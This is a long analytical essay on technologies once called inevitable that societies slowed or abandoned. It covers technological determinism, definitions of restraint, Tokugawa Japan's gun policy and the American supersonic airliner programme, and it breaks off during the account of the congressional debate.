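# Technologies Once Called Inevitable That Societies Abandoned or Slowed

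## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Twentieth-century governments, companies and scientists forecast many technologies that never arrived or that found few users. Five of these cases left a long public record: supersonic airliners, nuclear-powered aircraft, nuclear explosions for digging canals and freeing natural gas, the use of radiation to keep food from spoiling, and human cloning to produce children. In each case, people with money or authority described the technology as bound to come. Historians and philosophers use such cases to ask how much control societies have over which technologies they adopt, and some writers on artificial intelligence now use them to ask whether anyone could slow it.

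| Technology | Purpose | Who expected it | Greatest effort | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Carry passengers faster than sound | British, French, US and Soviet governments | 1962–1976 | None in service since 2003; new designs in development |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Keep bombers aloft for days without refuelling | US Air Force and its allies in Congress | 1946–1961 | No crewed aircraft has flown on reactor power |
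| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Dig canals and harbours, free trapped gas | US and Soviet atomic agencies | 1961–1988 | None since 1988 |
| Food irradiation | Kill germs and insects, slow spoilage | US Army, atomic agencies, UN bodies | 1953–1980s | Legal in dozens of countries, little used in the West |
| Human reproductive cloning | Produce a child with one person's genes | A few fertility doctors and the Raëlian sect | 1997–2004 | No confirmed birth; illegal in dozens of countries |

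Legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists atomic planes among the technologies whose development many people at the time thought inevitable. The word "inevitable" leaves unclear exactly what they believed.

### Five claims under one word

The weakest claim a person can make by calling a technology inevitable is feasibility, meaning nothing in physics or engineering rules it out. A stronger claim is that somebody will build it (development), and a stronger one still is that many people will use it (adoption). A forecaster may attach a date to any of these claims. Another claim, futility, is that people who oppose the technology cannot change the outcome.

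A technology must be feasible to be developed and developed to be adopted, but it can be feasible without being developed, or developed without being widely adopted. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound for twenty-seven years, but only fourteen aircraft entered service, with two airlines. Anyone who predicted in 1962 that engineers could build such a plane was right, but the engineers' success was no evidence for the prediction that the world's airlines would fill their fleets with it, which turned out to be wrong.

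Unlike the other claims, futility compares two possible histories. Write P(A | R) for the probability that a technology is adopted if people resist it, and P(A | no R) for the probability if they do not. The futility claim is that the two are about equal. A technology that would have failed anyway also meets this condition, because both probabilities are near zero. Calling a technology inevitable therefore requires both probabilities to be high as well as about equal. An inevitability claim is that a technology will be built or widely used whatever people decide, whereas an ordinary forecast may already allow for the decisions the forecaster expects people to make.

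### Technological determinism

Strong claims of inevitability usually rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The historian Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, described it as the widely held belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change, and then criticized it. Most of the scholarly debate is about technology's effects on people, but the claim about its origins matters more to whether a technology was bound to appear.

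The classic defence of the idea that technology follows a fixed path is *Do Machines Make History?* by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967). Heilbroner argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on that path, and that no society could reach nuclear power before it had mastered electricity. One reason is that nobody can build what nobody yet understands. The other is that inventions depend on the general competence of industry. James Watt needed iron cylinders that fitted their pistons, which metalworkers could not make until they could cast and bore accurately enough.

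Heilbroner's argument is persuasive about the order in which technologies appear. But he limited it to societies interested in creating and applying such technology, and he pointed out that Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine long before anyone used steam to power a mill. A fixed sequence sets the earliest point at which a technology can appear but not the latest, and a society need not take the next step.

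The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted theories called determinism into normative, nomological and unintended-consequence accounts, according to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blog review of the 1994 essay collection that includes his chapter. On a normative account, technology seems to run itself because people have come to treat efficiency and productivity as the only standards worth applying. On a nomological account (from the Greek for law), the laws of nature and the present state of technology permit only one future for society. Unintended-consequence accounts are based on the observation that technologies have effects nobody foresaw or can control. Bimber thought that only the nomological kind deserved the name, since norms can change and unforeseen effects don't amount to a law. He also thought nomological determinism was implausible as a theory of history,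 and urged scholars to drop the word "determinism".

Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, published his own typology in 2015 and wants to keep the word. He went through the types again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, while he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. One is technological politics, in which people pursue political ends through design; the boulevards of Paris, he said, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is the inertia of existing systems, such as cities that planners have spread out around the car. He also includes unintended consequences and large patterns that seem not to depend on what anyone wants, such as the long rise in the speed of transport. He explains such patterns by military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology until a rival uses it to gain an advantage,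 and then the group must either adopt it or lose its resources to the rival.

His main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them to stop making guns. The policy lasted some two centuries, until an American squadron arrived in 1853 with steamships and cannon. This is good evidence that a society can refuse a useful weapon for a very long time, and equally that outsiders can decide when the refusal ends. It is little evidence about technologies that give their owner no great advantage, such as supersonic airliners, since countries without them lost very little to countries that had them.

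Dafoe also noticed that researchers who study daily decisions tend to conclude that people are in charge, while those who study centuries tend to see structural forces at work. Case histories of cancelled programmes describe votes, memos and budget meetings, so they will make choice look important for the same reason.

Hughes and Dafoe have both used the case of London's electricity supply, and they draw nearly opposite morals from it. Early in the twentieth century Chicago had one consolidated system, while greater London had 65 utilities and 70 generating stations, which ran on ten different frequencies. Hughes found nothing wrong with the engineers or their equipment. The cause lay in Acts of Parliament, from 1882 on, which kept suppliers within the old boundaries of parishes and counties because the British valued local government. Politics had shaped the machinery. Dafoe's reply is that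 the arrangement survived only until it cost too much, at which point Britain built a national grid. (He puts the change at the Second World War, though Parliament had legislated for the grid in 1926.)

Each is right about a different period, and Hughes's later idea of technological momentum accommodates both. In this view, society shapes a technological system while it is young, but the system increasingly shapes society as it matures and gathers investment, jobs and habits. If that is correct, the claim that resistance is futile can start out false and become true. None of the five technologies in the table reached the mature stage. For example, planners had not laid out any city around supersonic airports, and no farm economy depended on irradiation.

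Few historians now defend strict determinism, but public discussion has changed little. Hughes complained in 1991 that the news media talked as though computers would impose new patterns of work. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), politicians and computer scientists now talk about AI the same way, as an outside force that people can only adapt to.

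### Simultaneous invention

The best-known evidence for inevitability comes from the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who asked in 1922 whether inventions are inevitable and listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had apparently made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had a telephone in 1876, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both had natural selection by 1858. Ogburn's explanation was that inventors build with what their culture already contains. No one could have invented the streetcar in the last ice age because the parts did not exist, but once the parts for an invention are available, several people will put them together at nearly the same time.

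Some of the entries are weaker than these. The list credits Samuel Langley with the flying machine alongside the Wright brothers because of his unmanned models. It counts Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity and the similar results of three botanists in 1900 as one simultaneous discovery, although they were thirty-five years apart and almost nobody noticed Mendel's work in between. It also credits both Erasmus Darwin and Lamarck with the inheritance of acquired characteristics, a theory biologists later rejected. That two people arrived at the same mistake suggests that some of these coincidences reflect the shared assumptions of a period. Heilbroner, who used simultaneous invention as his first piece of evidence for a fixed path, admitted that the notion of simultaneity is impressionistic.

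Despite these objections, the evidence shows that few inventors are indispensable. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone. But the evidence can't show that every possible invention gets made, because Ogburn and Thomas could list only things that somebody had invented. When many people are able to invent something, it can still be made if one of them fails or has scruples. An obstacle that all of them face, such as a law, a ruinous price or a cheaper way of doing the same job, can still prevent it. The argument also covers only invention, so it doesn't support the claim about adoption.

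Dafoe has a more careful version, which he applies to neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. The breakthroughs could not have come much earlier, because computing was too expensive, and were unlikely to come much later, because once computing is cheap any doctoral student can run the experiment. This argument gives a rough date as well as an outcome. But it depends on experiments becoming cheap enough for a student to pay for, which has never happened with airliners or nuclear explosives. Cloning has come much closer, which makes it the hardest of the five cases for a determinist to explain.

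### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is the most exact statement of the long-run form of the idea. Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, which projects get funded this decade affects only the order and timing. A neglected capability will be developed eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

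Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even unending effort never achieves it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as other research continues, for example because a permanent ban works.

The condition leaves open whether research will continue, and Bostrom allows that a person might accept the conjecture while expecting science to stop before it has finished. But the condition applies to research and development as a whole, so it still holds when a government cancels a single programme, and the cancellation does not refute the conjecture.

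Even when the condition holds, Bostrom does not predict when a capability will arrive. He also refers to capabilities rather than particular machines. The US Air Force, for example, wanted nuclear-powered bombers in order to strike targets on other continents, but ballistic missiles provided that capability instead. Bostrom notes that having a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, and that the results of technological development may depend on the order in which technologies appear and on the laws and customs that surround them.

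The conjecture therefore implies much less about the technologies in the table than it seems to. Supersonic passenger flight, nuclear excavation and food irradiation already satisfy it, since people have done all three. One could accept the conjecture and still expect all five technologies to go almost unused for as far ahead as anyone would want to forecast. It is discouraging for somebody who hopes to stop a technology for good, but it is no objection to seeking a fifty-year delay or trying to develop a safer technology first.

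### What would count against each claim

A proof that physical law forbids a device would show that it is infeasible. Without one, the evidence is a series of well-funded attempts by competent people that all failed, which is weaker because the next attempt may have better materials. No observation can refute the claim that a technology will be developed if the claim has no date, since even a ban that had lasted three hundred years would be compatible with it. A date makes the claim testable. The most informative failed prediction is then one where a closely related technology works but nobody goes ahead with the predicted one. Sheep have been cloned, for example, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned child.

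Few buyers after decades of legal sale is evidence against a claim that a product's wide adoption is inevitable. The forecaster must say beforehand how much use would count as wide. Otherwise, someone could cite irradiated spices alone as proof that the forecast for food irradiation was right. A claim with a date is the easiest to refute because the date passes, although forecasters often move it.

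The claim that resistance is futile is much harder to test. The best evidence would be two places with the same access to a technology but different policies towards it, whose outcomes stayed different. London and Chicago come fairly close. Even such comparisons can mislead, because opposition does not arise at random. It may form against a technology that is about to succeed, which makes resistance look useless, or against one that is already failing, which makes resistance look powerful.

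In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) points to American school districts that began to ban smartphones after years when everyone treated them as a fact of life. The bans count against the idea that a familiar technology is beyond anyone's control. They do not show that the districts could have kept smartphones out of the country, and Eisikovits does not suggest that they could.

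The evidence against Dafoe's competitive version would have to be stronger. It would have to show a society refusing a technology that its rivals have and profit from, yet keeping its independence for generations. Japan managed this for two centuries before it no longer could. Nuclear weapons may be a better test, since by Maas's count states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. However, several of those states were protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, so they kept the advantage without building their own.

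## How to tell restraint from failure

Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that someone able to pursue it still wants. Many technologies stop because people no longer want them, though decades later it can look as though somebody refused them. The states that dropped nuclear weapons programmes under an ally's protection, for example, may have lost nothing they still wanted. People often confuse restraint with four other things.

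Some technologies are abandoned because they don't work, rather than out of restraint. In the 1980s American weapons scientists worked on Project Excalibur, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which they hoped would shoot down missiles, but they never produced a usable weapon. Others are abandoned because few people want them. AT&T began selling a video telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970, and the equipment worked, but hardly anyone subscribed.

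A substitute ends a technology by meeting the same need better or more cheaply. In 1963 the US military's Project West Ford put several hundred million copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals around the world. Communications satellites could already do the same job, which is enough to explain why nobody launched more needles, without crediting the astronomers who protested.

The last is delay. Infighting among officials delayed both India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles, as Maas noted in his essay for Verfassungsblog, but both countries eventually got them. A deliberate pause, such as a five-year government moratorium, is also a delay, because the people who impose it expect it to end. An open-ended refusal counts as restraint for as long as it lasts, even if it collapses after thirty years.

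### Two definitions

Maas defines restraint as a decision, for any reason, to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses a different concept. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concern about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. These concerns include ethical objections and risks to people who have no recourse. They also include risks the decision-maker does not believe in, as when protesters force a government to give up a technology.

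Maas requires a decision with no end date but accepts any motive. AI Impacts accepts a stop of any length but requires a large incentive and a particular kind of motive. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew the boundary even more loosely, including actors who merely hesitated or were cautious.

The two definitions sort some cases differently. Maas counts Excalibur among the projects that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists it among cases that are not resisted temptations, along with the "AI winters" in which funding for AI research dried up. Maas's explanation is more doubtful, because the laser had not worked. He also includes the French hovertrain, whose abandonment he attributes to conflicts of interest within the state's elite. This case may meet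 his definition, but it is not a resisted temptation, because nobody gave up the train for fear of harming others.

In vaccine challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. Researchers run such trials for some diseases, including malaria, so societies have not withheld the method indefinitely. Under Maas's definition, this is at most a case of slowing. AI Impacts, which has studied the trials in detail, nonetheless treats them as a resisted temptation.

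The AI Impacts definition is suited to studying whether concern for strangers can outweigh profit. A wider definition is needed to study whether societies can refuse a valuable technology at all, though Maas's is wide enough to include projects that hardly anyone minded losing. A reasonable compromise is to require, as AI Impacts does, that somebody still had a reason to want the technology, but to allow any motive for restraint, as Maas does. Historians can then record the motive separately for each case.

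### Four questions to put to any case

| Question | Useful evidence | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Was it feasible at the time? | Working prototypes; engineers' estimates from before the decision | Technical failure |
| Did someone who could gain still want it? | Orders, lobbying, licence applications, smuggling | Lack of demand, or a substitute |
| Did stopping take a decision? | A law, vote, cancelled budget or refused licence | Inventors or buyers went elsewhere |
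| Did the stop survive later demand? | What people did once the price fell or a rival appeared | Delay |

Feasibility has to mean what competent people judged feasible before the decision. If a device looked promising in 1960 and proved impossible in 1990, giving it up in 1965 could still have been real restraint, because the people who did so believed it would work.

Whether anyone still wanted the technology is usually harder to establish. Officials who cancelled a project tend to say afterwards that it had no future, and its former engineers tend to say the opposite. People's actions are better evidence than their recollections. Someone who applies for a licence, moves abroad to continue the work or buys the product illegally still wants the technology.

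Two of Maas's examples show why we should ask separately whether anyone decided against a technology. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Maas gives this as a case where nobody had noticed an easy improvement, so nobody could have refused it. He also notes that investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The imaginary ban seems to have worked about as well as a real one, but no authority had ever decided to impose it.

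The fourth question sometimes cannot be answered. If nobody has wanted a weapon since a treaty banned it, there is no way to tell whether the treaty is strong or worthless until somebody does.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, is one of the best-known examples of a society abandoning a technology. Maas lists a 250-year Tokugawa "firearms ban", and Dafoe tells a similar story of rulers who paid gunsmiths to stop making guns. Both accounts resemble the one in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College.

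*A Giant Step Back*, a review by the historian Richard Watt (1979), summarised Perrin's story. Portuguese sailors brought two matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths quickly learned to make excellent copies. By 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, and twenty years later the Japanese invaders of Korea had 40,000. The samurai, who had spent their lives mastering the sword, hated a weapon that let hastily trained peasants kill them. Once the wars ended, the government made gunmaking a monopoly and allowed very little of it.

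According to lupusyonderboy's Substack post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the shogunate required gunsmiths in 1607 to move to the town of Nagahama and clear every order with the government, which approved almost none but its own. In 1673 the government's standing order was for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next.

Perrin told this story as an argument against inevitability. He complained that people talk about progress as an unstoppable force outside human control. RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb* quotes his reply that progress is "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop". Watt doubted that an episode from a feudal society, closed to the outside world and enjoying a long peace, could establish such a general claim.

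Historians of Japan have since disputed both the facts and the moral. Tamara Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) draws on Japanese archival research to show that guns remained common, especially in villages, where people used them to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's samurai had 200. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few in which both sides shot to kill, the local lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

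On this evidence, the rules mainly governed who could carry weapons in public, and covered swords more than guns, because rulers wanted samurai to look different from everyone else. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) likewise describes firearms that served as tools or ceremonial objects depending on who owned them. Samurai schools taught marksmanship as a martial art, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warrior class despised the gun.

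Guns were at least clearly feasible in Japan, which had been mass-producing them for decades. Dutch traders later offered the shogun more advanced flintlock pistols, but he was not interested.

Whether anyone who could gain from guns still wanted them depends on which people and which guns. Villagers wanted farm guns and generally got them, though some bought unregistered ones from local smiths when the official process was too slow. The disagreement is about whether anyone still wanted guns for war. Lupusyonderboy quotes the historians Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, who hold that peace removed the need. "Guns went out of style because war ended," as Totman put it. Chinese Martial Studies' *Forgetting about the Gun* (2020) describes the dispute as one between Perrin's emphasis on "culture" and "choice" and the historians' more hard-headed political analysis.

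A third historian, Alexander Astroth, sides partly with Perrin. He argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and so kept them from regional lords who might have rebelled. The timing of production supports him. Smiths in Sakai, a port near Osaka, made 3,883 guns in 1653, nearly forty years after the last great siege of the civil wars. If peace alone had ended demand, output should have collapsed much sooner. The steepest falls came around 1673 and 1700, as the shogunate tightened its rules first around Edo, its capital, and then across the country. Part of the decline may have happened because the country already had enough guns, since a matchlock could last for generations. Still, the government searched travellers for guns on the roads into Edo, which suggests it thought some people wanted to bring them in.

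The two explanations also overlap, because the shogunate kept the peace partly by limiting the lords' access to weapons. It did choose to restrict guns, but it did so to protect itself by controlling who had them. The case therefore fails AI Impacts' test, because the harm the shoguns feared would have fallen on the shoguns themselves.

Japan's halt in gun-making also ended when a new kind of demand arose. By the middle of the nineteenth century the shogunate was urging the same lords to make guns, and after 1853 foreign weapons arrived in large numbers. Romanchev (2024) points out that the Japanese used them in the civil war that brought down the shogunate rather than against foreigners.

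The Tokugawa case is best described as two centuries of restraint in making and improving guns for war, while Japan kept using guns for other purposes. The restraint lasted as long as the government could shut out foreign rivals. This is considerably less than Perrin claimed, and it also weakens Dafoe's version, in which a society refuses a useful weapon altogether. But Perrin's critics can go too far the other way when they leave out the government's choices.

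### Is restraint undercounted?

Maas thinks that historians generally make the second mistake. He argues that people remember new weapons and failed arms treaties, while a weapon that nobody built gets only a footnote. His survey covers only cases with a public record, so it leaves out any technology that a government considered and dropped without leaving documents. Some proposals may have vanished so completely that nobody now knows they were serious. Even where a record exists, a historian may assume that the sponsors stopped because they saw the technology would never work, and would otherwise have raced for it.

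The point about motives is the most useful part of the argument because historians can check it. If engineers' reports from before a cancellation were optimistic, the claim that the technology was never viable is a later story. The point about missing records is sound but supports Maas's case less than it seems to. Records of technical failures and unwanted products get lost too, and most ideas that fail probably do so without anyone forbidding them. There may well be many more cases of restraint than anyone has listed, but that doesn't mean restraint accounts for a larger share of all the technologies that stopped.

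The opposite bias also exists, since someone looking for restraint is likely to accept doubtful examples of it. Maas's longlist held about 160 candidates at one stage, and he said that many needed much further analysis and that his ratings of how strong the restraint had been were subjective.

Early electric cars are one of the doubtful examples. Maas writes that they had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But electric cars may have lost because they were worse value. Their heavy batteries held little energy, which limited them to short trips, while a driver could refill a petrol tank in minutes. Ford's Model T, on sale from 1908, also made petrol cars cheap.

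Culture and engineering are hard to separate here. Drivers had to start early petrol cars with a hand crank, while electric cars needed no cranking and suited short journeys in town, which is partly why people thought of them as cars for women. The image Maas describes was real, but the limits of the battery helped create it. The image probably mattered less than range and price.

Whoever is right, the electric car is not a case of restraint, because nobody decided to withhold it. Many separate buyers chose something else, and manufacturers followed them. Even if every one of those buyers had cared only about looking masculine, the result would still have been lack of demand and a successful substitute. The car also fails the fourth question, because it came back once lithium-ion batteries were good enough. Maas includes it among delays, not deliberate refusals, but it would be a mistake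 to add up both groups and call the total a record of restraint.

The objection that the technology was never economic is weaker against his other examples. A project can be a poor investment for the public and still have sponsors who want it badly, so someone has to decide to stop it. High cost is then a reason for restraint, just as fear of an accident would be. Cost counts against calling the outcome restraint only when everyone, including the sponsors, agrees that the project is too expensive.

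### What a list of endings cannot show

Suppose that careful research confirmed all 160 of Maas's candidates. It would still be impossible to say how often restraint succeeds. The success rate is

success rate = S / (S + F)

where S is the number of technologies that people tried to stop and did stop, and F is the number that they tried to stop and could not. A list of stopped technologies gives S and leaves out F. If people had tried to stop 200 technologies, 160 successes would be a rate of 80 per cent. If they had tried to stop 16,000, it would be 1 per cent. AI Impacts has the same difficulty, because it finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing for technologies that somebody had an incentive to pursue and did not.

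Such lists are also a poor guide to causes. If public protest came before three quarters of the cases where a technology was stopped, that would be evidence that protest works only if it came before a smaller share of the technologies that went ahead. Checking this requires a comparison with the technologies that went ahead. Maas's claim that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict has the same weakness, since it depends on how often governments pursued tempting technologies as well as how often they held back.

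A list can still refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology, because one sound case is enough. Detailed histories can also show how a technology was stopped, who made the decision and what they knew. But writers on inevitability know about supersonic airliners, nuclear-powered aircraft and the other three cases because they stopped, so these cases can't show how often technologies are abandoned or slowed.

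To estimate the odds, a researcher would have to choose cases by how they began, for example by tracing what happened to every technology that a legislature debated banning in a given decade. Maas's count of nuclear weapons programmes comes close to this. It includes the states that built the bomb as well as those that gave up, so it gives a success rate of a kind. But it covers only one weapon, which is exceptionally expensive and hard to build, and which the two superpowers worked hard to keep other countries from getting.

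## Supersonic airliners: public money withdrawn and flight over land banned

Good records survive of who wanted the American supersonic airliner, who doubted it and who ended it. Congress stopped funding the aircraft in 1971, and the government held it back further in 1973 by banning civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Britain, France and the Soviet Union built supersonic airliners despite hearing much the same doubts.

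### The sonic boom

An aircraft that flies faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes in the air. The waves pile up into shock waves, thin layers where the pressure jumps almost at once, which spread out behind the aircraft like the bow wave of a motorboat. Every part of the aircraft makes its own shock wave, but on the way down they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people below hear a crack like thunder or a double bang. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, describes the process in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to replace the ban.

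Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, which is how much the shock raises air pressure above normal, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf, so a boom of 1 psf raises it by about a twentieth of one per cent. Walking down a tall flight of stairs changes the pressure on your ears by about as much. The boom is alarming because the change takes only a few thousandths of a second, fast enough to sound like an explosion and rattle windows.

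A sonic boom is stronger when the aircraft is heavier, because the air has to hold up more weight, and weaker when the aircraft flies higher, because the shock has farther to travel. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, not just at the moment it "breaks the sound barrier", and everyone in a strip tens of miles wide beneath the route hears it as the plane passes. The boom from one flight from New York to Los Angeles would reach millions of people.

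### Kennedy's commitment

The aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force all wanted the American government to pay for a supersonic airliner. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1974 chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, these advocates generally believed that it was "the next inevitable advance in commercial aviation". The wording is Primack and von Hippel's, and they sympathised with the opponents. Still, both sides in the later debate argued about a fleet of some 500 aircraft, so the advocates plainly expected the world's airlines to buy it in large numbers. Concorde's sales later refuted this kind of claim that airlines would inevitably adopt supersonic aircraft.

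Foreign plans made an American supersonic airliner urgent. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde jointly, and in June 1963 Pan American World Airways, the leading American international airline, announced options to buy six. That month a committee under Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended an American project, and within days President John F. Kennedy announced one in a speech at the Air Force Academy. Speaking there helped his standing with the Air Force, which was unhappy that he had cancelled its B-70 supersonic bomber.

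The economics were in doubt from the beginning. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had itself concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST [supersonic transport] program." Even the manufacturers competing for the contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets. Primack and von Hippel think the officials involved saw that the technology was premature but felt compelled by international competition to pursue it.

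Kennedy did, however, write down in advance what would count as a reason to stop. He told Congress that the programme might need redirecting or ending on any of three grounds:

1. Engineers could not satisfactorily overcome the technical problems.
2. The aircraft would not have satisfactory economics.
3. Its sonic booms would disturb the public unduly.

The proposed airliner was to weigh 350,000 pounds, carry 35,000 pounds of passengers and cargo for 4,000 miles, and cruise at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound, for about the same operating cost as existing jets. At that speed, friction with the air would make the skin too hot for aluminium, so the builders would have to use titanium, which is more expensive and harder to work. The sonic boom was to stay below 2 pounds per square foot (psf) while the aircraft accelerated and below 1.5 psf while it cruised. The proposal expected the public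 to accept 1 psf, with scattered complaints at 1.5 psf, probable complaints at 2 psf, particularly at night, and significant complaints at 2.5 psf, which it compared to "close range thunder or explosion".

### How the design outgrew its limits

The original plan left very little room for error because only a tenth of the aircraft's weight was payload. If the rest, the structure, engines and fuel, had come out 5 per cent too heavy, the excess would have been almost 16,000 pounds, nearly half the payload. The designers could recover the lost payload only by making the whole aircraft bigger.

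The FAA, which managed the US supersonic airliner programme, picked a Boeing design in 1967 with wings that swung outward for take-off and folded back for fast flight. After another year's work, Boeing admitted that the machinery for moving and holding the wings was too heavy. The FAA could accept an uneconomical aircraft of the original size, build a larger one with a louder sonic boom, or cancel the programme. It chose the larger aircraft, and an official told the *New York Times* anonymously, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

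| | Kennedy's objectives, 1963 | Boeing's later design |
|---|---|---|
| Gross weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while cruising | below 1.5 psf | about 2 psf |
| Boom while accelerating | below 2 psf | about 3.5 psf |
| Engine noise | no louder than existing international jets | far louder than any modern jet |

The final aircraft weighed as much as a Boeing 747. Its sonic boom at cruising speed had reached the level at which Kennedy's officials thought the public would probably react, and its boom during acceleration was well beyond the worst they had described.

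The US space agency, NASA, warned in 1960 that designers should consider engine noise early. But by the time the FAA chose an engine, designers were trying to save every pound, and noise, too, was no longer a serious factor in the comparison. The FAA picked a louder engine from General Electric over a relatively quiet one from Pratt & Whitney.

### The Oklahoma City test

By then the FAA already had evidence about how people respond to sonic booms. In 1964 it had aircraft fly supersonically over Oklahoma City, home to about 300,000 people, eight times a day for five months. The flights produced about 1,200 booms, with an average overpressure of 1.3 psf. Pollsters then asked residents whether they could learn to tolerate booms of this strength, and 73 per cent thought they could. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster and received a total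 of $218,000.

Supporters of the aircraft could take this as good news, since nearly three quarters of the city seemed willing to put up with the booms. General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the programme, said in 1968 that "people will come to accept the sonic boom", as they had the unpleasant side effects of other advances in transport. His prediction had some basis, because people who lived near airports had already learned to tolerate a good deal of jet noise. It also implied that opposition would fade whatever people felt at the time. The FAA relied on this prediction, and many of its market estimates assumed that airlines would fly supersonically over land.

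An airline can prosper even if a quarter of the public dislikes what it sells, because those people can buy something else, but people under a flight path can't avoid the sonic booms. I therefore think the relevant number is the 27 per cent who didn't think they could learn to live with the booms, which across a whole country would be tens of millions of people.

The test was also milder than regular supersonic service would have been. The average boom was weaker than Kennedy's cruising limit, and about a third weaker than the one Boeing's final design would have made. The flights took place by day, and everyone knew they would end. Oklahoma City was also likely to be sympathetic, because an FAA centre and a large Air Force base employed many of its residents. These conditions mostly favoured the aircraft, although people polled during a test may exaggerate how much they would mind a permanent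 service. The government's own science advisers grew more sceptical that the aircraft could ever fly supersonically over populated areas.

### How Congress changed its mind

Opponents of the sonic boom had no organisation until March 1967, when William Shurcliff, a Boston scientist who had been a liaison to the wartime atomic bomb project, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with John Edsall, a Harvard biologist. Shurcliff ran the League in the evenings from his house and sent press releases to some 200 newspapers. Newspapers widely reprinted his "bang zone" maps, which showed the areas that would hear regular booms, and his handbook on the boom sold more than 100,000 copies. The League grew to about 4,000 members, whose donations paid for most of the campaign against the American aircraft and about a third of the British campaign against Concorde.

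Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme when he became president in 1969, and both were unfavourable. One was by a committee of senior officials, whose panels doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets and concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. They also found that Concorde was in trouble over noise and operating costs, so the foreign competition that had prompted the programme was not materialising. The other review, by outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts and withdrawing government support.

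All three of Kennedy's grounds had now been met. Boeing had failed to build a light, quiet and economical aircraft, though Concorde's progress suggested that a supersonic airliner of some kind was feasible. The economics were poor, and the public would not accept the sonic boom. Nixon went ahead anyway that September, because he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". Kennedy's list did not bind anyone to act on it, and the people responsible for applying it wanted the aircraft.

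The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Henry Reuss, a Wisconsin congressman, forced the release of the officials' papers, but the Garwin report stayed secret until long after the debate, so its text can't have changed any votes, though Garwin himself probably changed some. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, mentioned the report in public, and congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify. He told them that each time Boeing missed a specification, the FAA wrote an easier one. He also said that at 125 perceived-noise decibels, one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together at the permitted 108. His arithmetic is right, because decibels are logarithmic and a difference of 17 is a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50. DuBridge, who had advised against the programme in 1969, now defended it, explaining to a congressman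 that he was "a soldier".

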